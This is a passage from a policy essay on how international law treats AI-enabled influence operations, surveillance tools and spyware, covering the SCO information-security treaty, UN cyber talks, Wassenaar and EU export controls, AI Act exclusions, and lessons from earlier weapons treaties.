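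Armies must also take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks. This rule probably fits the posts about Evin best, but it is vague, and no court seems to have applied it to propaganda.

In peacetime, the main legal limit on influence operations by states is the rule against intervening in each other's affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it concerns a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system, and uses coercion. An operation that altered the vote count in an election would meet both conditions. An operation that persuaded voters with false stories would meet the first, but it is doubtful that it would coerce anyone. Some lawyers argue that deceiving people on a large scale takes away their free choice. The difficulty with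 this argument is that ordinary foreign broadcasting also tries to change votes and sometimes misleads.

Campaigns often start with stolen emails, but stealing them is not clearly unlawful either. When asked about election influence in *Existing International Law Applies Online and Offline*, a Cipher Brief interview about the Tallinn Manual, one legal expert began by saying that "espionage is not prohibited".

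Incitement is the clearest case in which words alone can break international law. The Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime. The tribunal for Rwanda held a founder of the radio station RTLM responsible for incitement that its staff broadcast in 1994, without needing to call the station a weapon. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires its parties to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to violence based on national, racial or religious hatred. The United States has a reservation to this provision because of its free-speech law.

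Governments can also break the law by encouraging others to break it. The court in the Nicaragua case found that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by giving the Contra rebels a manual on psychological operations. A state might therefore be responsible if it supplied a militia with a chatbot that produced advice to shoot prisoners, whether or not the chatbot was classed as a weapon.

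### Who stopped the campaigns, and how well they worked

In September 2025, the BBC reported that a Russian-funded network was paying people to post propaganda before Moldova's parliamentary election. An undercover reporter joined the network, and its organisers told participants to write posts with ChatGPT. The BBC counted at least 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had drawn more than 23 million views since January in a country of about 2.4 million people. The BBC linked the network to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch.

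The governing pro-European party kept its majority, with just over half the vote. This result does not show that the campaign failed, because nobody knows how people would have voted without it. View counts are also weak evidence of influence, since one person can watch many videos without believing them.

Measurements of the other campaigns are no better. Anthropic said none of the personas' posts went viral. Citizen Lab found that few real users engaged with the Iranian network, though some posts got tens of thousands of views.

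Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people under better conditions. In a study that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, likely Trump voters who chatted with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier research. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas most people scroll past a post in a second or two. Persuasive personas that hold long private chats would be a bigger concern than cheap videos.

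Most of the response to these campaigns came from companies and domestic authorities. Anthropic banned the accounts that broke its terms. The European Union had sanctioned Shor in 2023 for destabilising Moldova, but this did not stop the network. No weapons treaty applied to any of the campaigns. Moldova could argue that the campaign against it broke the law on non-intervention, but that law offered little remedy. The Seoul Blueprint on military AI mentions information operations, but it is voluntary and Russia never endorsed it.

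### The Shanghai agreement

Russia, China and their partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a regional security bloc, have long argued for treating some information as a weapon. They issued a joint statement on information security in 2006 and signed a treaty, the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, in June 2009.

The treaty defines an "information war" as a confrontation between two or more states in the information space. Its possible aims include damaging information systems, undermining political and economic systems, "psychologically manipulating masses of the population" and forcing a state to make decisions in its opponent's interest. "Information weapons" are the "information technologies, tools and methods" that states use to wage such a war.

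This definition depends entirely on purpose. A computer virus is an information weapon if a state uses it in an information war, and so is a television studio, a translation program or a social media account. The Claude personas would be information weapons if one state had commissioned them to destabilise another. The evidence Anthropic published does not prove that this happened.

The treaty also lists a separate threat: spreading information harmful to the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" of other states. This covers private people and organisations as well as governments. The information need not be false, although the treaty's first example is information that distorts the picture of a state's political system or of its domestic and foreign policy. The other examples are promoting terrorism, separatism or extremism, and inciting ethnic or religious strife. The treaty's detailed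 description of the dangers of information weapons mentions air defence, missile defence and government systems, but not propaganda. Most hostile speech therefore seems to fall under this separate threat, even though the definition of information war includes mass manipulation.

The treaty defines information weapons broadly but imposes limited obligations. The parties promise not to carry out information attacks on one another's resources, and to develop international law that limits the spread and use of information weapons. The treaty does not ban possessing them, which would be nearly impossible because the category includes most of the media.

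### The draft codes and the censorship objection

In 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, proposed an International Code of Conduct for Information Security to the UN. States that accepted it would have promised not to proliferate information weapons, and to cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability.

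A 2015 version of the code, sponsored by six members, dropped the phrase "information weapons". It still asked states not to use information technology to interfere in one another's affairs or undermine their stability. It narrowed the language on content to incitement to terrorism, separatism or extremism, and to ethnic, racial or religious hatred. The revisions answered some objections, but neither version won enough support for the UN to adopt it.

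Western governments objected that such a code would license censorship. Britain told the UN Secretary-General in 2013 that it did not accept the term "information security" in this context, because governments could use it to justify controls on expression beyond those that human rights law allows. The 2009 treaty gives some grounds for this objection. It recognises a right to seek, receive and share information but allows the law to restrict that right to protect national security and public safety. The International Covenant also permits restrictions for national security, but only if they are necessary, a condition the treaty does not mention.

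Its wording could also cover much legitimate speech. A foreign newspaper that exposed corruption in a member state could be accused of distorting the picture of that state's political system, and a campaigner for regional independence could be accused of promoting separatism. An agreement to curb such information would give a government an international justification for silencing critics at home and demanding that other governments do the same.

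Supporters of the SCO approach can reply that the harm is real and that Western governments restrict hostile information too. In March 2022, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the EU, and an EU court upheld the ban on RT France that July. The EU also tracks what it calls "foreign information manipulation and interference", a term that covers much of what the 2009 treaty describes as a threat.

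The EU's term, however, concerns deceptive and coordinated behaviour, such as running fake accounts, while the treaty's list concerns the content of information. Under a rule about behaviour, the Moldovan network would be a problem because paid posters pretended to be ordinary citizens, but a newspaper that printed the same opinions under its own name would not. The ban on RT is hard to defend on this basis alone, since RT does not hide who runs it.

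A rule against states running covert, automated personas abroad would be narrower than any ban on information weapons and easier to reconcile with free speech. It would be hard to enforce, because investigators would have to prove which government was behind the accounts. It would also restrict Western armed forces, some of which run covert online campaigns.

### Influence operations in the UN cyber talks

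The UN has discussed the security of information technology through a series of temporary groups since 2004. The last was the Open-ended Working Group, which ended in July 2025. In these talks, states agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, which IISD records as non-binding. Under the norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, for example, but none of the norms deals with disinformation.

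Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) reports that governments disagreed over whether the working group's mandate covered disinformation. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, warned that deepfakes and manipulated content could damage countries recovering from conflict. China worried that governments would politicise disinformation when they blamed others for cyber incidents.

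A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced the temporary groups and held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. Disinformation was among the top concerns at the session, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). Iran and Israel both complained of it on 21 July, according to the machine-made transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Iran accused the United States and Israel of "disinformation and cognitive operations" and of manipulating Instagram, X and Telegram to incite violence. Israel described a "dangerous convergence of cyber manipulation and psychological warfare".

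Albania gave the most concrete example. State-backed hackers attacked four of its public institutions in March 2026, including the parliament and post office, and someone then used Telegram to spread disinformation about the attacks. Albania thought the aim was to make the hacking seem worse and weaken trust in the state. It warned that AI made young people easier to manipulate, but it did not say that AI had produced the Telegram messages.

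States disagree about whether to negotiate a binding agreement. Cuba asked for one, and *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAIIS, reports that Russia did too. The United States said the Global Mechanism was "not a vehicle for new legally binding agreements" and argued that such an agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others.

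EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) on threats covered ransomware, AI models that exploit software flaws, and hackers working for states, but not information manipulation. Canada, by contrast, condemned Russian information manipulation. The EU may have wanted to limit this forum to attacks on computer systems, since a debate about harmful content would suit the sponsors of the old codes.

Micronesia warned that vague definitions of disinformation can suppress dissent and independent media, and urged states to adopt precise, time-bound definitions that respect human rights. Such definitions would meet the main Western objection to the Shanghai texts without denying that disinformation does harm. No state at the meeting appears to have offered one.

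The Mechanism's working groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, and the first group's subject is emerging threats to critical infrastructure. A fake evacuation order that hackers sent through a national warning system would fit that subject, but the Moldovan TikTok network would fit only if delegates counted elections as critical infrastructure, as the United States has done with its own voting systems since 2017.

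## Surveillance and intelligence systems

Armies, police forces and intelligence services also use AI to collect and search information about people. Face-recognition software compares a face in a picture with stored images. Phone-location analysis shows where people go and whom they meet. Video-analysis software, such as Project Maven's, labels what appears in drone footage. Operators secretly install spyware on phones to read messages, track movements or switch on the microphone. Governments did most of this before machine learning, but a service that could once follow a few hundred people can now search the records of millions.

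Surveillance and intelligence tools cannot engage a target and are not designed to cause physical harm, so they fall outside the Geneva definition and most national definitions of a weapon. Spyware comes closest because it breaks into a device, and journalists often call it a cyberweapon. But the Tallinn Manual's test requires injury or damage, which spyware usually avoids causing so that the phone's owner won't notice it.

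The law of war has good reason to treat spying differently from attacking, because an army cannot verify a target without information. The 1907 Hague Regulations expressly permit measures to obtain information about the enemy. Some surveillance tools may still need an Article 36 review as means of warfare. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), armies may deploy such tools as "means and methods of warfare", in which case IHL governs their use. A program that feeds drone video to a unit planning strikes would probably count as a means of warfare, while a camera at a passport desk would not.

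### The Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States, Russia and nearly all EU members, on which goods should need an export licence. Its members keep one list of arms and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They change the lists by consensus, which has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant each licence. At least 22 other states, including Israel, apply the dual-use list.

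Members have added five kinds of surveillance tool to that list since 2012 (Bromley and Maletta 2025, *Export Controls and Spyware*). The table's last column gives, for each entry, a similar product that the wording seems to leave out.

| Entry | Added | What it covers | What seems to fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.A.1.f | 2012 | Equipment that intercepts mobile phones over the air, such as fake phone masts and fake Wi-Fi hotspots | Software that gets the same locations from phone apps |
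| 5.A.1.j | 2013 | Systems that search traffic on a national-scale internet network by name, address or number and map people's relationships | A system for one company's or university's network |
| 4.A.5 | 2013 | Systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software | The intrusion software itself |
| 5.D.1.e | 2019 | Police and intelligence software that analyses data from a communications provider | Software that analyses location records from a data broker |
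| 5.A.4.b | 2019 | Tools that get past a device's login and extract its raw data | A tool that copies a phone only after its owner unlocks it |

The five entries describe how a tool gets its data, regardless of whether it uses AI. None covers face recognition, so an exporter can sell a program that searches millions of photographs for one face without the program meeting the description in any entry.

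The intrusion entry has caused the most trouble. It leaves out the software installed on the victim's phone, so a traveller with an infected phone is not an exporter. But the systems it covers resemble those that security researchers use to test networks. Companies and researchers objected when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed adding the entry to American law, and the United States did not adopt a rule until 2021. In 2017, Wassenaar members added notes to exempt reporting software flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The notes do not clearly exempt testing tools, and some governments seem to require licences for the most advanced ones.

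The technical thresholds may leave many surveillance tools outside export controls. Bromley and Maletta found at least 15 companies in EU countries that make tools for extracting data from phones and computers, but EU governments reported only two applications to export such tools in 2021–22. The companies may be selling products that fall just below the threshold. But they may also sell mainly within the EU, and only 14 member states supplied data for 2022, so the low number of applications is weak evidence at best.

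Cloud services create another gap. If the spyware stays on the seller's server and a foreign police force logs in to use it, it is unclear whether the seller has exported anything. The answer depends on how each government's law is worded.

How governments handle export licence applications seems to be a bigger problem than which countries apply the Wassenaar list. More than half of the spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta counted are in India, Israel and Italy, all of which apply the list. China is the only country in their count that does not, though they warn that their sources cover Chinese and Russian companies poorly. Wassenaar's guidance recommends that members consider the risk of human rights abuses and breaches of the laws of war before they license conventional weapons, but it makes no equivalent recommendation for dual-use goods, the category that includes spyware.

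Wassenaar's list of arms includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence systems, which can cover surveillance software made for armies. A government may therefore have to license a program like Maven as an arms export, although it would not be a weapon under the Geneva text.

### The EU's rule for unlisted tools

The EU copies the Wassenaar entries into its dual-use regulation. In 2021 it added a rule, in Article 5, for surveillance tools that are on no list. The regulation defines these as dual-use items "specially designed" for watching people covertly, whether by monitoring their data in information and telecommunications systems or by extracting, collecting or analysing it.

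A tool that fits the definition needs a licence only if its intended use is bad enough, meaning internal repression or serious violations of human rights or IHL. Article 5 sets out three ways in which this can happen:

1. The national authority tells the exporter that the buyer has, or may have, such a use in mind. The exporter then needs a licence.
2. The exporter's own checks make it aware of such a use. It must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
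3. A member state passes a law that requires a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspicion.

Under the Council's guidelines, an item meets the definition only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Surveillance can be covert even when people can see the camera, if its images are diverted to a purpose they don't know about. Ordinary video cameras in public places fall outside the definition because they don't take their data from an information system. Face recognition that searches stored video could qualify, but only if it was specially designed for covert surveillance. A system that combines cameras and AI may also qualify when the cameras alone do not.

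A company that develops face recognition for airport gates can therefore truthfully say that covert surveillance was never the technology's main purpose, even if it now sells to a secret police force. Under the awareness test, an exporter must make reasonable checks and can't protect itself by asking nothing, but the guidelines require positive knowledge of the planned misuse. A sale may therefore fall outside Article 5 if the customer lies convincingly on the form.

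As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no case in which a government had told an exporter to apply for a licence under Article 5, or an exporter had come forward. Licensing is mostly confidential, so there may have been unreported cases. Only five member states had adopted the stricter rule on suspicion by October 2024.

The regulation also does little about surveillance inside the EU. A company needs no licence to send the five listed kinds of tool from one member state to another. In 2023 a European Parliament inquiry described governments that had used spyware against critics and opponents of the ruling party. Export controls do not apply to a government that writes its own spyware and uses it at home.

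### Voluntary rules on spyware

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities," the tools and services that companies sell for breaking into devices. Its first result was the Pall Mall Process (2025) Code of Practice for States, which 27 countries have signed. They agree to consider the risk of repression when they license exports, to have an independent body review their own use of these tools, and to explore ways of barring irresponsible sellers from government contracts.

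The code counts use as irresponsible, whatever the product, if it threatens security or human rights without proper oversight or is inconsistent with international law. The lawful purposes include national security and defence, so a government that spies on a journalist can claim a security reason, and no one has the job of deciding whether the claim is true.

A second text, for companies, followed on 11 November 2026. It asks sellers and investors to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed it, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. The guidelines carry no penalties, and the French foreign ministry said they did not call into question uses that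 states consider legitimate for national security and defence.

Campaigners had wanted more, including mandatory "kill switches" that would let sellers disable a tool, Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that there was no clear way to track what governments do to carry out either text. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, found little evidence in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) that countries had changed their behaviour after signing the code. Spyware companies were still present or had technical infrastructure in seven of the signatories, including France and the United States. This is weak evidence that the code has failed, since it doesn't ask governments to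 expel the industry, but no one has produced better evidence that it is working.

Brokers and resellers make the rules for sellers harder to apply. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls their opacity a gap in current policy. Even a developer that vets its customers carefully may vet only a reseller in a third country, and not the police force buying through it.

Binding law has done more in a few cases. The United States put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in December 2024 an American judge found NSO liable for hacking the devices of 1,400 WhatsApp users. Both measures applied to the company and not to the governments that had bought its software.

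### The exclusions in AI law

The two most important AI laws do not fill these gaps because, although they cover what a system does after someone buys it, they do not apply to security work.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army. It extends to systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. *Recital 24*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the military part of the exclusion on the basis of the EU treaties and the fact that public international law already governs defence.

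Because of the words "exclusively" and "in so far", the exclusion depends on the use, and the same product can move in and out of the Act. Recital 24 works through the combinations:

- If an army uses a civilian product for defence, that use is outside the Act.
- If police use a military product to investigate ordinary crime, even temporarily, the Act applies. The police force must make sure that the product complies.
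- If a company sells one product for both purposes, it must comply with the Act, but the army's own use stays outside.

A recital guides interpretation and isn't itself a rule, though this one fits the article's wording. It is less clear which police work counts as national security. A unit that follows suspected terrorists could describe its work as national security, which is excluded, or as public security, which is not. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* predicts legal uncertainty for this reason and argues that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied when governments made phone companies keep customers' data, even for national security. A court could narrow Article 2(3) in the same way.

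The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its convention on AI in 2024. Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. This second exclusion is optional, and it applies only if the activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Both exclusions depend on the activity rather than the tool, so neither would cover police using a military tool to catch burglars.

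South Korea's AI Framework Act has a similar exclusion. According to UNODA, two civil society groups compared it with the European one at an event on 1 September 2026, during the Geneva session, and considered what such exclusions imply for the weapons talks.

### From a passport gate to a strike list

Suppose an EU country buys a face-recognition system for its border from a company in another EU country, and its army later uses the same software and photographs to decide whom to bomb in a war abroad.

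| Step | Rules that apply | Rules that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The company delivers the system | Ordinary EU trade and product law | Wassenaar entries and Article 5, because nothing leaves the EU |
| A gate checks that a traveller matches the passport | Data protection law and the AI Act, which does not treat this check as high-risk | Weapons law |
| Cameras compare every traveller with a watchlist | Data protection law; the AI Act's high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Weapons law |
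| Police search the photographs for a robbery suspect | The same, under the data protection rules for police | The security exclusions |
| The intelligence service searches them for foreign fighters | National law and the European Convention on Human Rights; the AI convention if the state chooses | The AI Act |
| The army matches them with drone video and lists people to strike | IHL, and perhaps an Article 36 review | The AI Act, the AI convention and the Geneva definition |
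| The company sells the same system to a foreign army | Article 5, if covert surveillance was its main purpose | Wassenaar's five surveillance entries |

The high-risk duties include testing for accuracy, keeping logs and having trained people oversee the system. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as biometrics and migration, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For now, the border authority has few specific duties under the Act for its watchlist.

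Fewer rules apply where mistakes do more harm. If the software wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons, and the list has 10,000 names, about 95 of every 1,000 innocent people filmed will match a name by mistake. At the border this is a nuisance, because an officer can check the person's passport and fingerprints. An analyst with a drone picture can check neither, and blurred pictures taken from above would probably produce more false matches.

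IHL, including its duty to verify each target, applies to the army's strike list, and a face match establishes identity at most. But IHL doesn't require an accuracy test or a record of where a photograph came from. If the state treats the software as a means of warfare, its lawyers could ask for both in an Article 36 review. They might not think to, since the army has acquired no new equipment, only access to a border database.

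### Arguments over keeping security work out

Governments defend these exclusions first on grounds of sovereignty. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and several governments would probably have refused an AI Act that let officials in Brussels inspect their intelligence services. Governments also have a related concern about secrecy. A public register of high-risk systems is useful for job-screening software, but listing where a counter-intelligence service uses face recognition would help the people it is looking for.

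The strongest argument against including surveillance in an arms control treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is being used to search for missing children or for dissidents, and the same program can do both. States would also have to reveal their intelligence sources to prove they were complying.

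Defenders of exclusion also point out that other laws already restrict surveillance. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the British intelligence services' system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the interception.

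That judgment also weakens the argument from secrecy. The court assessed the safeguards around interception without publishing current operations, so outsiders can supervise secret work to some extent. But the applicants knew enough to sue only because Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, and people rarely challenge surveillance they don't know about. In October 2026, people in 99 countries learned of spyware infections from Apple's alerts (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*).

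It is also less certain that human rights law applies abroad, where the strike list in the example would matter. In 2001 the European Court held that people NATO bombed in Belgrade were outside the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. It took a wider view of jurisdiction in 2025, in a case about Russia's war in Ukraine. The United States, however, has long maintained that the Covenant does not bind it outside its own territory.

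The arguments from sovereignty and verification are good reasons not to put surveillance in a sixth protocol or under foreign inspectors, but much weaker reasons to have no rule about reuse. A government could require its own army to retest face-recognition software, on pictures like those it will use, before a border database contributes to any list of targets. It could do this in secret, without a treaty, and without giving up any intelligence it now collects.

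## What narrow and wide definitions did in earlier treaties

Nobody knows yet how armies will use the systems that the Geneva text leaves out, but earlier treaties also left weapons out. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this technically allowed Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, because soldiers released the gas from canisters. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the ban plainly covered. A wider definition would have removed Germany's excuse but might not have prevented gas attacks.

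A narrow definition can fail because manufacturers switch to designs it excludes or armies do more of what it leaves out, while a wide one can fail because the major powers won't join. The table shows how four later treaties defined what they cover, and which permanent members of the UN Security Council have stayed out of each.

| Treaty | What it covers | What it leaves out | Permanent members outside |
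|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any toxic chemical, unless its owner has a permitted purpose | Chemicals for industry, medicine, protection and policing | None |
| Protocol IV to the CCW, 1995 | Lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently | Dazzlers, rangefinders and accidental blinding by other lasers | None |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Mines designed for a person to set off by accident | Vehicle mines and munitions that an operator sets off | China, Russia, United States |
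| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Munitions that release explosive submunitions of under 20 kg each | Smoke, flares, air-defence munitions, and shells with a few heavy, sensor-guided submunitions | China, Russia, United States |

### Every toxic chemical, with exceptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon, including those that only incapacitate people temporarily, with one exception. The treaty text published by NTI, a Washington non-profit, exempts chemicals that their owner intends for a permitted purpose, provided that both the type and the amount suit that purpose.

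A government could get round a test of purpose by lying about why it holds a chemical. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains the condition about types and quantities as a protection against that. For example, a government with a hundred tonnes of nerve agent can't plausibly say that it is using it to test gas masks.

The convention also lists particular chemicals, and these lists determine what states must declare to inspectors. But a chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon counts even if it is on no list, as *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms. It was published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention. There is therefore little to gain from designing around the lists. Soviet chemists reportedly developed the Novichok nerve agents partly to escape the controls that governments were then negotiating.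 No Novichok was on the lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but it was still a chemical weapon. The parties added Novichoks to the lists the next year. Chlorine is unlisted because industry uses so much of it, but the OPCW's investigators treated the chlorine that killed people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018 as a chemical weapon.

The exception for law enforcement has caused more trouble. Police may use tear gas, but the parties promise not to use it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under fire can't tell it from something deadlier and might retaliate. Ukraine accuses Russia of routinely dropping tear gas on its trenches, and the OPCW found tear gas in samples from one Ukrainian trench in 2024. The police exception doesn't make that use lawful, but it does mean that almost every government has a legal supply.

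The rule was much less clear for stronger drugs. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Russia could call this law enforcement. The convention's parties took 19 years to settle the question, voting in December 2021, against Russian opposition, that spraying such drugs is not consistent with law enforcement.

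The Chemical Weapons Convention's breadth did not stop the major powers from joining, but this may be weak evidence about other weapons, because Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical stocks. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. They contrast chemical weapons with nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but which no nuclear power will give up.

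### Lasers designed to blind

Protocol IV is the narrowest of the four treaties. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". Lamberth and Scharre note that the drafters set no limit on a laser's power. The drafters also exempted accidental blinding by lasers with other military uses, such as disabling a tank's sights.

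This narrowness probably helped to bring in the United States, which resisted any restriction on such weapons until late 1995, shortly before the protocol was adopted. The United States joined in 2009. There is no good evidence that any army has since fielded a laser for blinding people, and Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success.

Dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm people's sight, have become ordinary equipment. American soldiers in Iraq shone them at drivers who approached checkpoints too fast, and lasers from their own side injured some soldiers' eyes. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding the crew of a Philippine vessel. A laser that only dazzles at 300 metres can damage an eye at 10, so a device with a lawful purpose can still blind someone. Under the protocol, armies are supposed to take feasible precautions against this. Some manufacturers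 have added a sensor that cuts the power when a person is too close.

The ban could also come to cover fewer lasers even if the lasers themselves don't change. It applies only to blindness that doctors can't correct, and a critic in Just Security pointed out that treatments for blindness are improving.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offers the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies have them. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the two cases differ in crucial ways. For example, armies gave up little when blinding lasers were banned, but many already use weapons that select their own targets and would have to replace them under a ban.

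### Mines that a person sets off

In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, Casey-Maslen (2010) traces the Mine Ban Convention to 1996, when the CCW's parties failed to agree on a total ban and instead tightened their rules on mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off. Canada invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and they finished in less than a year, working from an Austrian draft. The new treaty, which permits no reservations, covers any mine "designed" to go off through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Because the definition omits "primarily", a manufacturer can't defend a mine by pointing to some other main purpose.

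The drafters left out vehicle mines, even those with a device that explodes when someone tries to move them. They also left out munitions that an operator sets off, since the operator can check who is there. Australia's law on the treaty expressly excluded "command-detonated" munitions (Australian Government, 1998).

Some armies moved to munitions that an operator sets off. The Mine Ban Treaty allows the M18 Claymore, which fires steel balls in one direction, to be triggered by a soldier but not by a tripwire. Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and replaced its old mines with an operator-triggered design that leaps into the air and fires downwards. The US Army's Spider system also relies on a remote operator. Its original design included a "battlefield override" that would have let victims set off the munitions, but campaigners objected and the army later dropped the feature.

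This is mostly the result the drafters wanted, because a person now decides about each explosion. But a soldier can add a tripwire to a legal Claymore so that the victim sets it off, and it is not obvious that the treaty's word "designed" covers that. Some governments closed the gap in their own laws. Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* covers a mine that someone has "designed, altered or intended" for a person to explode, and Australia's law has similar wording. The parties have also never agreed on whether the treaty covers a vehicle mine so sensitive that a person's weight can set it off.

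It is hard to tell whether the ban increased the use of vehicle mines, because armies have other reasons to lay them. Ukraine and Russia would both have mined the approaches to their lines against tanks even without the ban.

By 2009 the mine ban's members had destroyed more than 42 million mines. In 2010 Casey-Maslen wrote that China, Russia and the United States were respecting many of the treaty's provisions although they had not joined. But in 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists Russia and Myanmar as extensive users. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports the resulting toll for 2025, although it includes casualties from other unexploded ordnance.

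### An exemption that rewarded autonomy

A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives over a wide area, and many fail to explode until someone touches them years later. The 2008 convention exempts a munition that avoids these problems by having all of the following features, which the Parliament of Australia and Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, both reproduce:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
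2. Each weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if the self-destruct fails.

The SMArt 155, a German shell with two sensor-guided submunitions, meets these conditions. Its makers, including Rheinmetall, had developed it well before the negotiations, so the drafters fitted the exemption to the shell. Rheinmetall's interest in the wording therefore does not show that it redesigned anything. A similar French-Swedish shell, the BONUS, also predates the treaty. Germany and France, both parties to the treaty, have sent shells of this kind to Ukraine, so use of the exempt shells has grown.

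The conditions are strict enough to exclude an American competitor, Textron's CBU-105 bomb. It released 40 small warheads that searched for vehicles and destroyed themselves if they found none, but the limit is nine warheads. Textron stopped producing the bomb in 2016 as orders fell, and did not build a version that met the limit.

The third condition requires a degree of autonomy. In 2008 that was a humanitarian improvement, because a submunition that can find a tank is less likely to hit a civilian. The same feature now makes the SMArt 155 an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition and, in some uses, under the Geneva text. Drafters who require smarter weapons to close one gap may create a problem that a later treaty has to address.

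Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any party to the convention since it joined, and 42 parties have destroyed stocks of 1.49 million. But all 18 countries that produce these weapons, or reserve the right to, are outside the treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 in Ukraine. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) describes an American plan to move nearly 50,000 cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, partly through Bulgarian companies, although Bulgaria is a party.

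In 2011 the CCW's parties considered a narrower protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States supported it, but about 50 states refused because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look legitimate. Nobody knows whether the weaker ban would have saved more people by binding countries that own most of the stocks. Rejecting it at least left in place the stricter rule that members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had already accepted.

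### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Campaigners feared that others would follow. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) quotes a speaker who warned of a "domino effect" that had already reached the mine treaty.

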